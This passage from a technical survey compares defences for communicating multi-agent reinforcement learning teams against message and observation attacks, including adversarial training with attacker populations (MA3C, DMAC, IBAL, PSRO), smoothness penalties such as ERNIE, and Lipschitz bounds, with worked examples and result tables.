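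Overfitting to one attacker is a related problem, in which the team learns that attacker's habits and remains vulnerable to others. The clearest examples come from attacks on actions. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that disrupts one agent and then the agents that assist it, along with WALL, a method for training teams against it. In the 2026 experiments, on a StarCraft II map with three soldiers a side, a team trained with WALL won 83.3% of games under the Wolfpack attack but none under the interaction-breaking attack, which its training did not include.

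An attacker can also be too strong for the team to learn from. If the team loses every episode, all its actions earn about the same reward, so it can't learn which ones are better. Limiting how much the attacker can change messages helps prevent this, as does raising the attack's strength gradually. The 2026 method increases the maximum probability of its action attack by 10% only when the team's success rate is at least 80%. It also attacks no more than half the team. On one StarCraft map, training worked best when the attack targeted at most one agent at a time, and attacking larger groups made a robust policy harder to learn.

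### A game between attacker and filter

Xue and colleagues tried to break the cycle by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Their solution uses policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017 that keeps old policies instead of overwriting them. Each round has four steps:

1. Play every stored defender against every stored attacker and record the average returns in a table.
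2. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures in which neither side can gain by changing its own probabilities.
3. Train a new attacker against the defender's mixture, and a new defender against the attacker's mixture.
4. Add both to the store. Stop if neither improves on the policies already there.

In the example with cars B and C, let the return be −10 for a crash and 0 for a safe crossing. PSRO starts with a team that listens to B and an attacker that corrupts B. The team's best response is to listen to C, which it always does at the new equilibrium. The attacker then learns to corrupt C. The table now holds two policies for each side, and the team crashes when both sides pick the same car. At equilibrium, each side picks B or C with equal probability. The expected return is −5, compared with −10 for either of the team's fixed policies against an attacker that has learned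 it. No new policy does better against the equilibrium, so the process stops.

The defender in Xue and colleagues' game is a filter that detects suspicious messages and reconstructs them, so the agents' weights don't change. Compared with a single trained filter, the mixture of filters that PSRO produced raised the team's return from 40.74 to 41.75 in the easier predator-prey game and from 31.91 to 35.38 in the harder one. On two StarCraft maps, the return rose from 11.32 to 12.36 and from 16.33 to 17.70. The gains in Traffic Junction were about 4% and 5%. With two malicious agents on larger StarCraft teams, the gains were 2% and 8%.

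The improvements are modest but consistent. Xue and colleagues did not report the most telling test, freezing the finished mixture and training a new attacker against it, as they had done with the single filter. PSRO finds an equilibrium only if every training run finds a true best response, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

### MA3C: many attackers on every channel

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces MA3C, which trains the communicating agents themselves. The paper assumes that an attacker can change every message by a bounded amount and treat each channel differently. Some channels matter much more than others, and two receivers may respond differently to the same change.

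This makes the attacker's task large. $N$ agents have $N(N-1)$ directed channels, so if each message has $d$ numbers, a single attacker must choose $N(N-1)d$ numbers at every step. One of the StarCraft maps has 11 agents, so with 20 numbers per message, the attacker would choose 11 × 10 × 20 = 2,200 numbers. MA3C splits the work among $N$ cooperating attackers, one for each sender. Each attacker observes what its sender observes and alters only that sender's messages, so in this example it would choose 10 × 20 = 200 numbers. With 22 agents, a single attacker would choose 9,240 numbers, while each cooperating attacker would choose 420.

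The attackers share the reward $-R$, so they form a cooperative team. They train with a multi-agent version of TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. A central critic takes the true state and all the message changes as input and estimates how much damage the attackers will do over the rest of the episode. Each attacker adjusts its output to increase this estimate. The algorithm uses two such critics and trains both towards the lower of their estimates, which limits overestimation. Yuan and colleagues also trained a single attacker in place of the team, using ordinary TD3. The cooperating attackers did more damage than the single attacker, given 500,000 samples on each of two tasks.

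For most tasks, the absolute changes to a message must add up to exactly $\varepsilon$ (a 1-norm budget). The attacker therefore can't leave a message alone and wait for a better moment, but it can change numbers that the receiver barely uses.

#### Keeping the attackers strong and different

One set of $N$ cooperating attackers counts as a single member of MA3C's population, which has 20 members. The population changes in rounds:

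1. Pick a quarter of the members at random and train a new version of each on 10,000 further samples against the current team.
2. Run the team under each new version for ten episodes. An encoder network turns each episode into a vector, and the average of the ten vectors describes that attacker.
3. Find the existing member with the closest description. If the distance is above a threshold, keep the new attacker and discard the oldest member. Otherwise, keep whichever of the two does more damage.

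The encoder learns by helping a second network predict the environment's next state from the current one, so its vectors have to capture how the attacked team behaves. Two attackers may therefore change quite different numbers and still count as similar if the team fails in the same way under both. On the StarCraft map where a scout must guide two fighters to the enemy, the attackers in the population made the team fail in several ways. One made a fighter wander off and leave its teammate to fight alone. Another altered the scout's messages so that both fighters walked to a place with no enemy.

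When the team trains, it faces one randomly chosen attacker from the population in each episode. In most tasks, the team trains on 205,000 samples, the population goes through ten rounds, and the cycle repeats 15 times. MA3C gives all 20 attackers equal weight, however dangerous they are, so the team maximizes its average performance over the population. PSRO instead gives more weight to the attackers that matter at equilibrium.

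#### Results against unseen attackers

Yuan and colleagues tested six tasks in which agents broadcast their observations. In Hallway, agents start at random positions in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same moment. In Gold Panner, a grid world they built, one agent can see the gold and has to bring the others to it. The other two tasks are StarCraft battles. The baselines were a team with no defence, one trained with random noise, one trained in turns with a single attacker, and one trained against a population without the diversity rule. They also tested AME, whose certificate does not cover attacks on every channel. The team in the single-attacker baseline also trained against saved earlier versions of that attacker, which made the baseline stronger.

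| Success rate under unseen attackers (%) | Hallway, 2 corridors | Hallway, 3 corridors | StarCraft, 3 agents | StarCraft, 11 agents | Gold Panner, 4 regions | Gold Panner, 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 0 | 26 | 57 | 38 | 30 |
| Random noise | 61 | 13 | 51 | 54 | 41 | 48 |
| Single attacker | 63 | 88 | 28 | 61 | 81 | 76 |
| Population, no diversity rule | 57 | 96 | 54 | 61 | 68 | 71 |
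| MA3C | 91 | 98 | 67 | 62 | 81 | 76 |

MA3C is the best or joint best on every task. The StarCraft map with 11 agents is a weak test, since even the undefended team kept a success rate of 57%. In Gold Panner, learned attackers harmed undefended teams much more than random noise of the same size. With four regions, these teams had a success rate of 86% under random changes and 38% under learned attackers.

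On the smaller StarCraft map, the team trained against a single attacker and its earlier versions scored 28% against new attackers, barely above the 26% for the team with no defence. This kind of training was also unstable on the smaller Hallway. Even with no attack, the team's success rate averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 48 points across runs, so some runs had learned almost nothing. One possible cause is that the attacker was too strong for the team to learn from.

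The 20 "unseen" test attackers were new, but they came from a fresh population trained with MA3C's own method, including its diversity rule. This probably favours a team that trained against the same sort of population. Yuan and colleagues also drew the test attackers from five stages of training, so some were weaker early versions. They reported the average over all 20, which a single attacker that defeated the team every time would lower by at most five percentage points.

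They also tested larger budgets, training at $\varepsilon = 10$ on the smaller StarCraft map and testing at up to 80. Every method got worse as the budget grew, but MA3C kept the highest win rate. Its robustness evidently extends some way beyond the training budget, although the objective does not guarantee this. A team already trained with MA3C also adapted faster than a new team when both were trained under much larger changes, such as $\varepsilon = 15$ instead of 2 in Gold Panner.

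All this takes a lot of computation. Training on the Gold Panner map with four regions took a little over nine hours with no defence, about 30 hours with a single attacker, and about 123 hours with MA3C.

### DMAC: training for the loss of busy channels

Message attacks do more damage when a team depends on a few channels. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication in T2MAC, a system that learns which agents should communicate at each step. The paper's method, DMAC, trains the team while a learned attacker cuts the channels the team relies on most.

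The attacker has one masking agent for each pair of teammates, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ of them. A StarCraft team of nine needs 36. Each masking agent sees the observations of its pair and a summary of the agents near them, and makes a yes-or-no choice: leave the channel open or close it in both directions. If closing channels cost nothing, the attacker could close them all and learn nothing about which ones mattered. Its reward therefore falls with both the team's reward $R_t$ and the number of closed channels $k_t$:

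$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t\,(w_1 R_t + w_2 k_t) + \xi}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ balance the two aims, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula works properly only if the sum stays on one side of zero, because the reward jumps from very large to very negative as the sum crosses it.

Once the attacker has learned which channels are critical, the team's communication policy is retrained with those channels closed, so it has to learn other routes for the information. In StarCraft, the standard deviation of channel use in T2MAC fell from 14.0 to 9.0. Use of the least-used channel rose from 8.2 to 15.2, while average use barely changed, from 28.6 to 28.4. In predator-prey, the standard deviation fell from 12.6 to 7.2, but average use rose by about 9%.

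The attacks in the tests changed the contents of messages, whereas closing a channel removes a message. One test used a learned attacker, and the other used random messages from the valid range.

| T2MAC's win rate under attack (%) | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attacker, no defence | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Learned attacker, filter of Xue and colleagues | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
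| Learned attacker, DMAC | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| Random messages, no defence | 32.1 | 37.7 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
| Random messages, DMAC | 69.9 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |

DMAC added between 25 and 33 points against the learned attacker. I2C, another system that learns whom to contact, showed similar gains, with its StarCraft win rate rising from 22.4% to 58.3%. These results are good evidence that robustness to missing messages carries over to false ones. A plausible reason is that a receiver with several sources for the same information depends less on any one of them.

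However, the learned attacker evidently did not always find the worst attack. In Traffic Junction, random messages lowered undefended T2MAC's win rate to 43.6%, slightly further than the learned attacker did. A better attack might also do more damage to DMAC. Spreading communication out also protects less against an attacker that can alter every channel at once, as MA3C's attackers do.

### Breaking interaction without touching messages

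Interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), which Lee, Kang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, shares DMAC's idea of cutting agents off from one another. Its StarCraft agents act on their own observations and send no messages, and the attack alters what they observe and do.

At the start of each episode, the algorithm splits the team at random into two groups. The observation attack zeroes the numbers in an agent's observation that have the highest mutual information with the other group's actions, meaning they reveal the most about what that group is doing. In practice, these numbers largely show where the other group's members are, so the two groups stop seeing each other. The action attack replaces some of the smaller group's actions with ones that are as unrelated as possible to what the larger group is doing. Under this attack, soldiers retreat instead of advancing with their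 teammates, and a medical unit moves away from the wounded.

On six StarCraft maps, IBAL won between 78.3% and 91.7% of games under this attack. No other method won more than 39.2% on any map, but only IBAL had trained against the attack. A test in which one teammate is missing from the start is fairer, because no method trained on that exact condition. With eight soldiers a side, IBAL won 87.0% of these games, and the next best method, WALL, won 25.4%.

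Lee and colleagues also tried weaker ways of disturbing the chosen observations during training. On the eight-soldier map, the win rate was 88.4% after training with those observations set to zero, 78.1% with Gaussian noise, and 38.5% with FGSM changes. They describe the test as the one with a missing teammate, but the 88.4% matches IBAL's result under its own attack. A test under that attack would favour training with zeros, so the results may not show that training should remove information completely instead of changing it slightly.

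The random split into groups is probably the useful idea for communicating agents. DMAC closes the individual channels that matter most, while a message version of IBAL would cut all communication between two halves of a team. These experiments don't show how well that would work, and they don't test false messages.

### What a population adds

In the MA3C experiments, most of the benefit of training against a population of attackers seems to come from making the attackers different from one another. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rate under attack was 66% for agents trained against a single attacker, 68% for those trained against a population without the diversity rule, and 79% for those trained with MA3C. The population without the rule gave better results than the single attacker on only two tasks, equal results on one and worse results on three, although Yuan and colleagues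 credit both populations with an advantage.

Other ablations gave consistent results. In Gold Panner with four regions, a population of five attackers worked well, and population size mattered less than the other settings tested. A population of randomly initialized, untrained attackers worked poorly, so attackers need to be strong as well as varied. How the difference between attackers is measured also matters. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the trajectory encoder with a simpler network, the team lost 19% of its clean success rate under attack, compared with 7% for MA3C and 21% with no diversity rule.

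The size of the advantage over a single attacker is less certain. The clearest result is on the smaller StarCraft map, where MA3C scored 67% and the single-attacker baseline 28%, with little variation between runs. The gap on the smaller Hallway is also large, but the standard deviations there are 22 and 42 points. In Gold Panner, the two methods have identical averages and standard deviations on both maps, which may be a copying error in the paper's table. If the figures are right, MA3C took about four times as long to train on the four-region map and gained nothing. The baseline also keeps a store of past attackers, which makes it partly a population, so a team trained against only the latest attacker might have done worse.

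Training against a population drawn from one family of attacks can still leave a team vulnerable to others. ROMANCE, a 2023 method, trains teams against a varied population of attackers that alter actions. In Lee and colleagues' tests, teams trained with it won between 1.0% and 39.2% of games under the interaction-breaking attack. WALL trains against a single attack strategy, yet its average over all test conditions was higher than ROMANCE's on all six maps, though only barely on one. The attackers in these populations also share the goal of lowering the team's reward. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) instead model a continuous range of adversary types, each with its own objective, and look for an equilibrium in which the team doesn't know which type it faces.

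## Penalties on sharp changes in a receiver's response

Training against learned attackers is slow because the team has to play through whole attacked episodes. A smoothness penalty uses ordinary episodes, in which the receiver acts on unaltered messages. At each step, the algorithm searches for the small change to a message that would most alter the receiver's decision, and adds the size of that alteration to the training loss.

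### What the penalty measures

Let $\pi(m)$ be the receiver's output after message $m$, with its own observation held fixed. The penalty is

$$R(m) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(m+\delta),\, \pi(m)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. If the output is a set of action probabilities, $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, with $p$ the probabilities before the change and $q$ those after it. It is zero only when the two sets match. If the output is a single continuous action or a list of action values, $D$ is usually a norm of the difference. Training then minimizes

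$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[R(m)]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the team's expected reward rises, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward the team should give up for a steadier response.

Suppose car A uses the logistic function to turn its margin of stop over go into a probability. Its clean margin of 0.4 gives a 59.9% chance of stopping. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an attacker can lower the margin to −0.2 and the chance to 45.0%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.044. The attacker can also raise the margin to 1.0 and the chance to 73.1%. This second change is harmless when a car is approaching, but its divergence is 0.041, so the penalty discourages it almost as much as the first.

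The penalty trains the receiver to give the same answer under attack as it would without one. Adversarial training instead trains it to give a good answer under attack, so it would ignore a harmless change in the answer. The penalty is convenient in reinforcement learning, where nobody supplies the correct action, but it also trains a receiver that makes a bad decision to keep making it under attack.

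### Ignoring the messages

A receiver that ignores its messages has a penalty of zero. Suppose B sends one number, $m$, which is 0.5 when its road is busy and −0.5 when it is clear, and the two cases are equally likely. A earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. It stops with probability $0.5 + wm$, cut off at 0 and 1, where training sets $w$ between 0 and 1. A always follows the message at $w = 1$, but at $w = 0$ it ignores the message and stops with probability 0.5.

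The average clean reward is $0.5 + 0.5w$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an attacker can move the stopping probability by $0.2w$. If $D$ is the size of that movement, training maximizes

$$0.5 + 0.5w - 0.2\lambda w$$

The best choice is $w = 1$ when $\lambda$ is below 2.5 and $w = 0$ when it is above 2.5. At $w = 0$, A stops listening, so its clean reward falls from 1 to 0.5 and its reward under the worst attack falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Adversarial training would keep A listening because it maximizes the reward under the worst attack, $0.5 + 0.3w$.

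Ignoring an input is sometimes the right response to a strong attacker. In the example, a budget above 0.5 lets the attacker make A choose wrongly more than half the time, so A would do better by tossing a coin. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar case with three states. An attacker that makes some states look like others reduces the best ordinary policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still gets some reward.

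At smaller budgets, A can do better if its response doesn't have to be a straight line. It can always stop for messages above 0.3, always go for messages below −0.3, and shift gradually from going to stopping in between. Altering either of B's two messages within a budget of 0.2 then has no effect on A's decision, so the penalty is zero and the clean reward is 1. For messages from a discrete set, Standen and colleagues suggest getting the same effect by replacing each altered message with the nearest valid one.

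This solution works because the penalty applies only near messages that agents send. Limiting the slope everywhere would be more restrictive. If the stopping probability could change by at most 0.5 per unit of message, A's clean reward could not exceed 0.75. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues more generally that one global limit can't suit every region of the input and may rule out the best policy. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) report in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that this trade-off led researchers from global to local smoothness, but that the original local method smoothed too little. They traced the failure to three mismatches between the method's theory and its code, and their corrected version produced smooth, energy-efficient walking in a four-legged robot.

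A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of robust communication unless the team also does better than one whose messages are switched off. Some methods instead reward senders for messages that change the receiver's action probabilities. *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transformer-Based Email Mechanism* (2023) does this, measuring the change with the same KL divergence. Such a reward might keep a channel in use while a penalty smooths the response to it, though the two terms would conflict.

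### From single agents to teams

Researchers began using the penalty in reinforcement learning around 2020, in work on single agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) mainly wanted agents to learn from less data. In simulated robots that obey physical laws, similar states usually call for similar actions, so favoring smooth policies narrows the search. They tried penalizing sharp changes in either the policy or the action values.

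Zhang and colleagues aimed at robustness and tested it with strong attacks on what the agent observes. They compared the penalty with adversarial training in which the attacker altered observations on half the training steps. These are their results for three simulated robots that learn to move:

| Reward with no attack / under the strongest attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
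| Ordinary training | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Adversarial training | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The penalty's results are impressive, especially on Humanoid. The comparison with adversarial training is less informative because the adversarially trained agents barely learned to move. It shows that attacking an agent while it learns can ruin its learning, but not how the penalty compares with adversarial training that works.

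For agents that choose the action with the highest value, Zhang and colleagues used a more lenient penalty, which lets the values shift as long as the agent's preferred action keeps a small lead over the others after any allowed change. On the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a ten-step PGD attack lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21, while the penalized agent stayed at 21.

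In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this version of the penalty to teams trained with QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' action values into one value for the team. They attacked every agent's observation at every step on four small StarCraft II maps. Their strongest attack, PA-AD, uses a learned policy to choose a wrong action for each agent and a gradient step to push the agent towards it. Under this attack, ordinary teams won almost no games, while teams trained with the penalty won 84% on average across the maps and teams trained adversarially against FGSM won 85%.

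So the penalty and a working form of adversarial training performed equally well. But Guo and colleagues added the penalty while the team was already training under FGSM attacks, so these results can't separate the effects of the two methods. On one map, with three soldiers a side, the team trained with both methods won 97% of games under FGSM but only 34% with no attack. Perhaps it had adapted to altered observations and become worse at acting on accurate ones.

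### ERNIE and the leader-follower gradient

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, developed the best-known version for teams, called ERNIE. It adds a separate penalty for each agent's policy and finds $\delta$ by taking $K$ gradient steps that increase $D$:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \delta^{k} + \eta\, \nabla_{\delta} D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta^{k}),\, \pi_\theta(o)\big)$$

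Here $o$ is the agent's observation and $\eta$ is the step size. The search starts from a small random change $\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the first step would leave $\delta$ unchanged.

Bukharin and colleagues found that plain training with this penalty could be quite unstable. Each update to the weights depends on the latest attack, and vice versa, and a small change in $\delta$ can cause a large change in the weights. In a team, every agent is also adjusting to teammates that are still learning, which probably makes the instability worse.

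Their remedy comes from Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*. A Stackelberg game has a leader, who moves first, and a follower, who responds. The leader can choose better by predicting the response. Here the leader is the set of weights $\theta$ and the follower is the $K$-step attack. Plain training treats the finished perturbation as a constant, but it depends on $\theta$, because the attack used the network's gradients to find it. Differentiating through the attack's steps gives an extra term:

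$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \delta^{K}}\,\frac{d\delta^{K}}{d\theta}$$

Suppose a receiver has one weight and outputs $wm$, and $D$ is the squared change in output, $w^2\delta^2$. With $w = 2$, $\delta^0 = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, one attack step multiplies $\delta$ by $1 + 2\eta w^2 = 1.8$, so $\delta^1 = 0.09$ and the penalty is 0.0324. Plain training holds $\delta$ constant at this value, which gives a gradient with respect to $w$ of $2w\delta^2 = 0.0324$. The correct gradient has an extra term of 0.0288, because a smaller weight would also have made the attacker's step smaller. It totals 0.0612, nearly twice the gradient used in plain training.

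In this example, the extra term disappears if the attack reaches the edge of its budget, because a slightly smaller weight would leave $\delta$ at the same limit. The term matters most for short attacks that stop inside the budget. It also increases the risk, already present in adversarial training, that the network learns to make the gradient search less effective instead of becoming smoother.

The calculation needs two more backward passes and a little arithmetic, so it doesn't take much compute. On a navigation task with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds with the standard algorithm MADDPG and 1.83 seconds with ERNIE. M3DDPG, which trains each agent against worst-case actions by the others, took 3.25 seconds.

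Zuo and colleagues had developed the method to improve language models on unaltered text. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, it scored 32.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier method they tested.

### What ERNIE achieved

In the main experiments, four agents control the traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. The reward falls with queues, waiting time, delays and emergency stops. Bukharin and colleagues trained the agents under fixed conditions, then changed the speed of the cars, the flow of traffic or the road network, or added noise to the observations. These are the average rewards when they added the penalty to COMA, a standard algorithm for teams, with standard deviations between 3 and 9:

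| Training method | Training conditions | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 | Cars at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA alone | −93.97 | −108.05 | −113.24 | −108.45 |
| Penalty, plain gradient | −83.07 | −84.66 | −101.37 | −91.69 |
| Penalty, leader-follower gradient | −78.39 | −86.37 | −102.45 | −91.73 |

The penalty improves results in every column, including the first, where conditions are the same as in training, which complicates the claim of robustness. Between training conditions and the heavier noise, ERNIE drops 24 points and COMA alone drops 19, so ERNIE leads under heavy noise because it learned a better policy to begin with. The penalty does reduce the drop under the lighter noise, where COMA alone falls by 14 points, ERNIE by 8 and the plain version by less than 2.

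The leader-follower gradient makes little difference under changed conditions in this table. For larger grids, the researchers copied the four trained agents to fill the extra junctions, and the results depend on the underlying algorithm. QCOMBO is another traffic-light method, based on action values.

| Training method | QCOMBO, 4×4 | QCOMBO, 6×6 | COMA, 4×4 | COMA, 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −401.6 | −320.7 | −384.2 | −330.6 |
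| Penalty, plain gradient | −221.2 | −213.2 | −369.4 | −319.2 |
| Penalty, leader-follower gradient | −217.2 | −152.6 | −394.1 | −337.3 |

With QCOMBO, the penalty sharply reduces the losses, and the leader-follower gradient adds another large gain on the biggest grid. With COMA, the leader-follower version is the worst of the three on both grids, although Bukharin and colleagues write that their framework again outperformed the baseline. In simple games with moving particles, the leader-follower gradient did at least as well as the plain one in every setting. The leader-follower gradient seems reasonable to try, but the evidence doesn't support using it by default.

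Over ten random starting points in two of the traffic settings, ERNIE helped by avoiding bad runs, while the best runs scored about the same with and without it. When car speeds changed, ERNIE beat having no penalty at every number of attack steps and every budget tested, so it doesn't seem to need careful tuning.

Network width mattered more. The researchers tested policies with 32, 64, 128 and 256 units per hidden layer, tuning the penalty so that all four did about equally well under light disturbance. Under heavier disturbance, the two narrow networks got much worse, while the two wide ones continued to do well. A wide network can follow the desired policy closely and still be smooth, but a narrow one may not be able to do both.

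ERNIE did as well as MADDPG or better at every level of observation noise in the particle games, which were navigation, predator-prey, tag and cooperative communication. In the usual version of cooperative communication, a speaker sees which landmark is the target and a listener has to go there, so the listener's observation includes a message. This game was the closest thing to a test of ERNIE on messages, but the noise covered the whole observation, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty protected the message. The observation tests also used noise instead of an attacker searching for the worst change, which makes them much easier than the tests of Zhang and colleagues.

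### Penalizing sensitivity to messages alone

ERNIE perturbs an agent's whole observation, so the claim that it can protect messages is inferred from related experiments. The mathematics partly supports this inference, because ERNIE's attack may change the message alone. At the same $\varepsilon$, the whole-observation penalty is therefore at least as large as the message-only penalty, so if the first is small, the second is too. In practice, however, a $K$-step search only approximates the maximum, and it may concentrate on the inputs that matter most, leaving the message almost untouched.

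Smoothing the whole observation can also suppress sharp reactions to the receiver's own sensors, which isn't necessary to defend against message attacks. If car A's own camera shows another car in the junction, A should brake hard, even if the image has changed only slightly. A message-only penalty would leave that reaction unchanged. It would be easy to build, since Yu and colleagues already describe the required inner search as an attack, which chooses the altered message that maximizes the KL divergence between the receiver's original and new action probabilities.

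No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a team with this worst-case penalty on messages alone. The nearest recent methods handle messages that a poor channel damages or shortens. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) trains agents whose messages may lose their last numbers when bandwidth is low. At each policy update, the algorithm picks a random cut-off, estimates the team's value with full and shortened messages, and penalizes any drop. Training raises the value of the shortened messages towards that of the full ones, and can't reduce the penalty by making the full messages worse. The penalty measures lost value, so unlike $R(m)$ it doesn't increase when an action changes harmlessly.

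*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds to the team's reward when intact messages have high mutual information with the receiver's actions, and subtracts from it when damaged messages do. A receiver that ignored all messages would lose the bonus for intact ones, which addresses the main weakness of the plain penalty. However, the method needs a model of which links are damaged. If an attacker slightly altered a message on a working link, the message would probably count as intact, and training would encourage the receiver to act on it. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related penalty to defend against teammates that misbehave.

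An older method deals more directly with small message changes. In *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020), agents save bandwidth by not resending a message that has barely changed, and the receiver reuses the old one. In the paper's example, the old message gives the first two actions values of 2.8 and 2.9, so the receiver takes the second, although the current message would have favoured the first. The method therefore trains the receiver to be more confident in its choice, so that small differences between old and new messages don't reverse it. These differences arise over time, but an attacker could choose much more harmful ones.

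*SCALE-COMM* (2026) penalizes an encoder whose message changes a lot after a small change in what its sensors detect. This helps with noisy sensors, but it does not replace smoothing the receiver, because an attacker on the channel alters the message after the encoder has produced it.

### Cheaper versions

A gradient penalty replaces the whole $K$-step search with one calculation. If $g(m)$ is the receiver's margin between two actions, then for a small infinity-norm budget

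$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |g(m+\delta) - g(m)| \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_m g(m)\|_1$$

where the 1-norm adds up the sizes of all the slopes. For car A's linear receiver this is exact, and gives the familiar $3\varepsilon$. For a real network it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of $m$. A response that is flat at $m$ and jumps a distance of 0.1 away has a gradient penalty of zero, although an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reach the jump. A $K$-step search can miss it as well if it starts on the flat part, but random starting points give it some chance.

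Random-noise consistency is simpler still. It adds noise to the message, runs the receiver again and penalizes the difference between the two outputs. *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation* (2021), a paper on text, cites earlier findings that worst-case changes smooth a classifier more effectively than random ones.

The difference grows with the length of the message. In the earlier example of 100 numbers with weights of 0.1, the worst change shifts the margin by $10\varepsilon$. If each number instead moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about $\varepsilon$. A penalty on the squared shift is then about 100 times smaller. A larger $\lambda$ can offset the smaller penalty, but random noise will still rarely expose a weakness that depends on many numbers moving together.

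Bukharin and colleagues included a version of ERNIE that uses Gaussian noise in place of the $K$-step attack. In the traffic experiments, it did well when the test added Gaussian noise to the observations, and poorly when the cars changed speed. They suggest that a change of speed alters the observations in ways that Gaussian noise doesn't resemble. But they drew the noise from a standard normal distribution, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, so the two versions differed in the size of their perturbations as well as the direction. Noise scaled to the attack's budget would more fairly test whether the inner search is worth the extra computation.

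## Lipschitz bounds on the influence of a message

A smoothness penalty relies on a search for the most harmful change to a message, and the search can miss it. A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of every change, including those the search misses. If the constants of the aggregator and the receiver are known, their product bounds how far any altered message can move a decision.

### Global and local constants

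A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if

$$\|f(m') - f(m)\|_q \le K\,\|m' - m\|_p$$

for every pair of inputs $m$ and $m'$. The smallest such $K$ is the global constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, describe it as a hard limit on how rapidly the output can vary. Its value depends on the norms. Car A's margin of stop over go, $2m_1 - m_2 - 1$, has a constant of 3 when the infinity norm measures the message, and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ when the 2-norm does.

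The logistic function, which turns A's margin into a probability of stopping, has a slope of at most 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects an earlier paper that gave the function's Lipschitz constant as 1. With the correct value, A's stopping probability has a constant of $3 \times 1/4 = 0.75$, so an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ can move it by at most 15 percentage points. The attack on this receiver in the previous section lowered it from 59.9% to 45.0%, almost the full 15 points.

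A local constant covers only a stated region, such as all messages within $\varepsilon$ of the one sent, and can be much smaller than a global one. If A's own camera raised the margin from 0.4 to 4, A would be nearly certain to stop, and the logistic function is almost flat there. Within $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the constant would be about 0.09 instead of 0.75. But a local constant must be recomputed for each message, and it does not limit the effect of an attacker's message outside the region. Interval propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of a network can take, can compute such local bounds.

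### Eight averaged messages

If a message passes through an aggregator $h$ and then a receiver $g$, the constant of the whole path is at most the product of the two:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g \circ h) \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$$

Suppose eight agents send messages to a receiver whose Lipschitz constant is 4 in the infinity norm. If the aggregator averages the messages, changing one of them by 0.1 changes the average by 0.0125 and the receiver's output by at most 0.05. If the aggregator sums the messages instead, the bound on the output change is eight times larger, or 0.4.

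| Attack | Change in the average | Largest change in output, averaging | Largest change in output, summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message moved by 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| All eight moved by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| One message replaced across [−1, 1] | 0.25 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

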